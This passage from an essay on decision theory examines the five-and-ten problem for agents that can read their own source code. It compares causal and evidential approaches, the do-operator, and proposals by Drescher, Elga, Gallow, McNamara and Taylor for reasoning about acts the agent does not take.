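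If the ban is right, P(A=10) doesn't exist, so it can't be zero. The agent directly calculates the payoff it expects from each act, and by U := A, taking the ten pays ten dollars. This is the influence diagram with an empty decision node, and the ban gives a philosophical reason for leaving the node empty.

But people do predict their own choices while they deliberate. A regular customer can be almost sure of ordering the usual and still read the menu with an open mind. The betting argument shows only that bets measure such expectations poorly, not that people lack them.

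A program with access to its own source code can't simply refrain from predicting itself, because its output is a theorem of arithmetic and the spurious proof uses no probabilities. A programmer would have to enforce the ban by keeping the proof search from drawing conclusions about the agent's own output. This would block the proof that leads the agent to take the five, but it could also keep the agent from finding out which other parts of the world run its code. The ban is then a design decision that the programmer still has to justify.

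### Choice as a computation

Gary Drescher, whose 2009 exchange with Yudkowsky contained a forerunner of the five-and-ten problem, has remarked that Pearl's formalism "models free will rather than mechanical choice". He objects that graph surgery represents an agent's choice as an exception to the mechanism, when the choice is part of the mechanism.

Drescher (2009), in *Choice Machines, Causality, and Cooperation*, gives an alternative account. He imagines an agent in a computer simulation whose program settles everything in advance. The agent can move one way and get fruit, or the other way and fall off a cliff. It works out what would happen in each case and moves towards the fruit. For Drescher, this computation is the choice. Saying that the agent made no choice because the outcome was settled is like saying that nobody added up a column of numbers because the total was settled.

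The agent avoids the cliff partly because it considers what would happen if it went over, so a conditional about an act it doesn't take helps determine what it does. But this is also true of the agent that takes the five, which avoids the ten because of a conditional about taking the ten. Drescher's account explains how a deterministic agent can choose, but something else has to explain why the conditional about the cliff is a good one and the conditional about the ten is not.

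Drescher's next example is an argument against cutting the arrow. A past state of the universe is a "P" state if the laws of physics imply that Drescher's right hand is up a billion years later. If he wants the universe to have been in a P state a billion years ago, he only has to raise his hand. Raising it doesn't change or cause the past, but he says he has as much choice about that past state as about raising his hand. By the same reasoning, an agent that takes the ten has a choice about whether its code returns 10. Drescher would accept the conditional "if I took the ten, my code would return 10 and I would get ten dollars". He says he has no formal theory of such conditionals, and he judges candidate theories by what they imply in test cases.

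### Bets on the laws and the past

Ordinary agents face the same difficulty if the laws of physics are deterministic. The past and the laws then fix every act, so a different act would require either a different past or a broken law. David Lewis preferred to suppose a small "miracle", meaning a violation of the laws just before the act. Others, including Cian Dorr, keep the laws intact and suppose that the past was very slightly different all the way back.

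Arif Ahmed used both answers to construct bets about which causal decision theory seems to give bad advice. *Causal Counterfactuals without Miracles or Backtracking* (Gallow 2021) gives a version in which the agent is certain that no miracle ever happens. Bet a pays $10 if there is no miracle and nothing otherwise. Bet b pays $1 if there is no miracle and $11 otherwise.

Bet a is obviously better. But suppose the agent accepts Lewis's view. If it expects to take bet a, it expects $10 and reasons that taking bet b instead would involve a miracle and pay $11. If it expects to take bet b, it expects $1 and reasons that taking bet a instead would involve a miracle and pay nothing. Either way, it concludes that bet b pays a dollar more. An agent that follows Dorr's view makes the same mistake when the bet is about the initial state of the universe.

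The do-operator gives the right answer to both of these bets. If the graph has no arrow from the act to the laws or to the past, setting the act changes neither, and bet a pays $10 while bet b pays $1. But holding the past fixed has a cost in a different bet of Ahmed's, which McNamara, in *Causal Decision Theory, Context, and Determinism*, sets out. H is a statement about the distant past. The agent is almost certain of the laws, and knows that under those laws it takes the cautious bet if H is true and the bold bet if H is false:

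| | H is true | H is false |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious bet | wins $1 | loses $10 |
| Bold bet | wins $10 | loses $1 |

The act doesn't affect H, and the bold bet pays $9 more whether H is true or false, so causal decision theory recommends it. But an agent that takes the bold bet almost certainly does so in a world where H is false and loses a dollar, while an agent that takes the cautious bet almost certainly wins a dollar. In *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, Kment compares a similar choice to betting that one is not taking that very bet.

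Suppose a program faces this bet about its own source code, where H is "my code outputs 'cautious'". A program that cuts the arrow from its code to its act calculates that the bold bet is $9 better whatever its code is, so it takes that bet and loses a dollar every time. The code affects this payoff directly as well as through the act, so the program's choice fails the test for an ideal intervention. Cutting the arrow did no harm in the ordinary choice between two bills because there the code affected the payoff only through the act.

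### Elga's proof

Some causal decision theorists accept the bold bet. Adam Elga argues that it has the same justification as taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem, since in both cases one act is better whatever the facts that the choice doesn't affect. Elga also proved that a causal decision theorist can't get every result they want here. *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist* (Fusco 2023) restates the proof.

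Let D be a deterministic theory that the agent strongly believes, and let H now mean that the past was one from which D predicts that the agent will raise its hand. In one problem, raising the hand is a bet on D and keeping it down is a bet against D. In the other, the agent gets a million dollars if H is true, plus a thousand for keeping its hand down. Causal decision theorists want to raise the hand in the first problem and keep it down in the second. Write P↑ for the probabilities the agent uses when it supposes that it raises its hand, and P↓ for those it uses when it supposes that it doesn't. Slightly rearranged, the proof runs:

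1. To keep the hand down in the second problem, however small the bonus, the agent needs P↑(H) ≤ P↓(H).
2. If the hand stays down and H is true, D made a false prediction. So P↓(H) ≤ P↓(not D).
3. To bet on D in the first problem, the agent needs P↓(not D) < P↑(D).
4. If the hand goes up and D is true, H is true. So P↑(D) ≤ P↑(H).
5. Together these give P↑(H) < P↑(H), which is impossible.

The do-operator avoids the problem because lines 2 and 4 do not hold under it. It leaves the probabilities of D and H the same whichever act the agent supposes, so it gives both wanted answers. But it also gives positive probability to an impossible combination, in which D is true and predicts a raised hand but the hand stays down. An agent with code s5 that takes the ten is the same kind of combination. Elga assumes that impossible combinations keep probability zero whatever the agent supposes, and using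 the do-operator requires dropping this assumption.

Fusco instead questions the assumption that the agent has the same probabilities in both problems. As an agent leans towards an act, it becomes more confident that the laws predicted that act, so its probabilities shift during deliberation. This reply requires the agent to predict its own choice while deliberating, which Levi and Spohn forbid.

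Kment combines evidential and causal decision theory. An agent should reason evidentially to the extent that it thinks facts outside its influence determine its act, and causally otherwise. This favours the cautious bet. The method also has the agent evaluate each act on the assumption that the act is compatible with the facts the agent can't influence. For an agent that knows its code is s5, taking the ten is incompatible with those facts, so the method assigns no value to taking it.

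### Which facts to hold fixed

Gallow keeps the causal approach but restricts which graphs count as correct, since anyone can write down a graph in which Donald Trump's 2016 election victory depends on whether Gallow cut some toenails that day. A correct graph's equations must continue to hold in every situation not too different from the actual one, and every combination of its variables' values must be possible.

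A graph can therefore contain the act and the laws, or the act and the initial state of the universe. Both graphs are correct. The first implies that the laws would still have held if the agent had acted differently, and the second implies that the past would have been the same. But no correct graph contains all three variables, because the laws and the past together rule out the other act. If the bet is on the laws and the past jointly, Gallow's theory gives no recommendation. Gallow doubts that there is a clear right answer, since it is unclear whether the combination is outside the agent's control.

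For the five-and-ten agent, this rule removes the code from the graph, so there is no arrow into the act to cut. The remaining graph, A → U, is correct for banknotes, and the agent may conclude that the ten pays ten dollars. If a clerk pays whatever a second copy of the code outputs, the result depends on which situations count as "not too different". The payment stays the same in a nearby situation where the hand slips, but changes with the act in one where both copies have different code. Gallow's bets have the same results whether nearby situations contain small miracles or slightly different pasts, but the clerk's payment depends on which they contain.

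In McNamara's account, a conditional holds fixed the answer to whatever question is salient in the context, provided that the act doesn't affect the answer and that every possible answer is compatible with every option. When the bet is on the laws, the salient question is whether the laws are true, so the agent bets that they are. In Newcomb's problem, the salient question is how much money the closed box contains, so the agent takes both boxes.

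In the bet on H, the agent might hold fixed the answer to either of two questions. The first is whether H is true. The second is whether the agent's theory of the laws is true and, if not, whether H is. The agent can't hold both answers fixed, because together they exclude one of its options. McNamara's solution is to hold neither fixed. The calculation is then the evidential one, in which the cautious bet is worth about $1 and the bold bet about −$1. On this view Elga's comparison with Newcomb's problem fails, because taking both boxes is better on every admissible reading of the conditionals, while the bold bet is better only on some. The solution gives the intuitive answer in each case, but it depends heavily on a judgement about which questions are salient.

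In the five-and-ten problem, McNamara's rule excludes the question "what is my code?" for the same reason that Gallow's excludes the variable. "What does each bill pay?" is a suitable question, and with its answer held fixed, taking the ten pays ten dollars. But McNamara's rule covers only possibilities that the agent has not ruled out. Ahmed's bettor doesn't know what the past and the laws of nature determine it to do, whereas an agent that has already proved it will take the five has ruled out every possibility in which it takes the ten.

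### Taylor's two alternatives

Jessica Taylor, who works on agent foundations, rejects supposing that a known program returns something other than what it does. Taylor considers a robot that learns its source code, takes one action, and later wants to say that it could have taken another. There are two ways to make sense of that claim without supposing an impossible world.

The first is counterfactual nonrealism, on which there is no fact about what would have happened. While the robot is undecided, several acts are compatible with what it knows, and it can use material conditionals to compare them. Once it knows its act, every conditional about the other acts is vacuously true and therefore useless. The five-and-ten agent may therefore use "if I take the ten, I get ten dollars" as long as it doesn't know what it will do. It doesn't need to cut an arrow, because both acts are still compatible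 with what it knows. But the original problem arose in this same position, because the agent can become certain too early that it will take the five. Nonrealism therefore probably needs the chicken rule or something similar, and would then share the rule's difficulties at the troll's bridge.

Taylor came to prefer policy-dependent source code, on which the robot's source code would have been different if it had acted differently. A proof that s5 returns 5 is then harmless, because an agent that supposes it takes the ten also supposes that its code is not s5. It reasons, "If I took the ten, I would have different code and get ten dollars." The agent keeps the arrow from code to act and reasons backwards along it, much as Drescher does with the raised hand. It must also suppose that its programmers wrote something else, and eventually that the laws or initial state of the universe, or some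 random event, was different.

A commenter objected that these changes could spread to the payoffs. Suppose an agent has taken the ten in each of many rounds. To evaluate taking the five, it has to imagine being a program that takes the five after the same history. Such programs might be most common in worlds where the bill offered alongside the ten is usually worth a hundred dollars and only rarely a five. The agent would then take the five because of what that bill would be worth in a world other than its own.

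Taylor replied that it is stranger still to suppose that a perfect maximiser gets the most money by taking the five. An agent that considers taking the five should expect to discover that it isn't a perfect maximiser. That seems right, but the objection was about the money rather than the strangeness. To value the bills correctly, the agent has to imagine different code while keeping the bills' actual values, and Taylor's proposal doesn't yet include a procedure for this.
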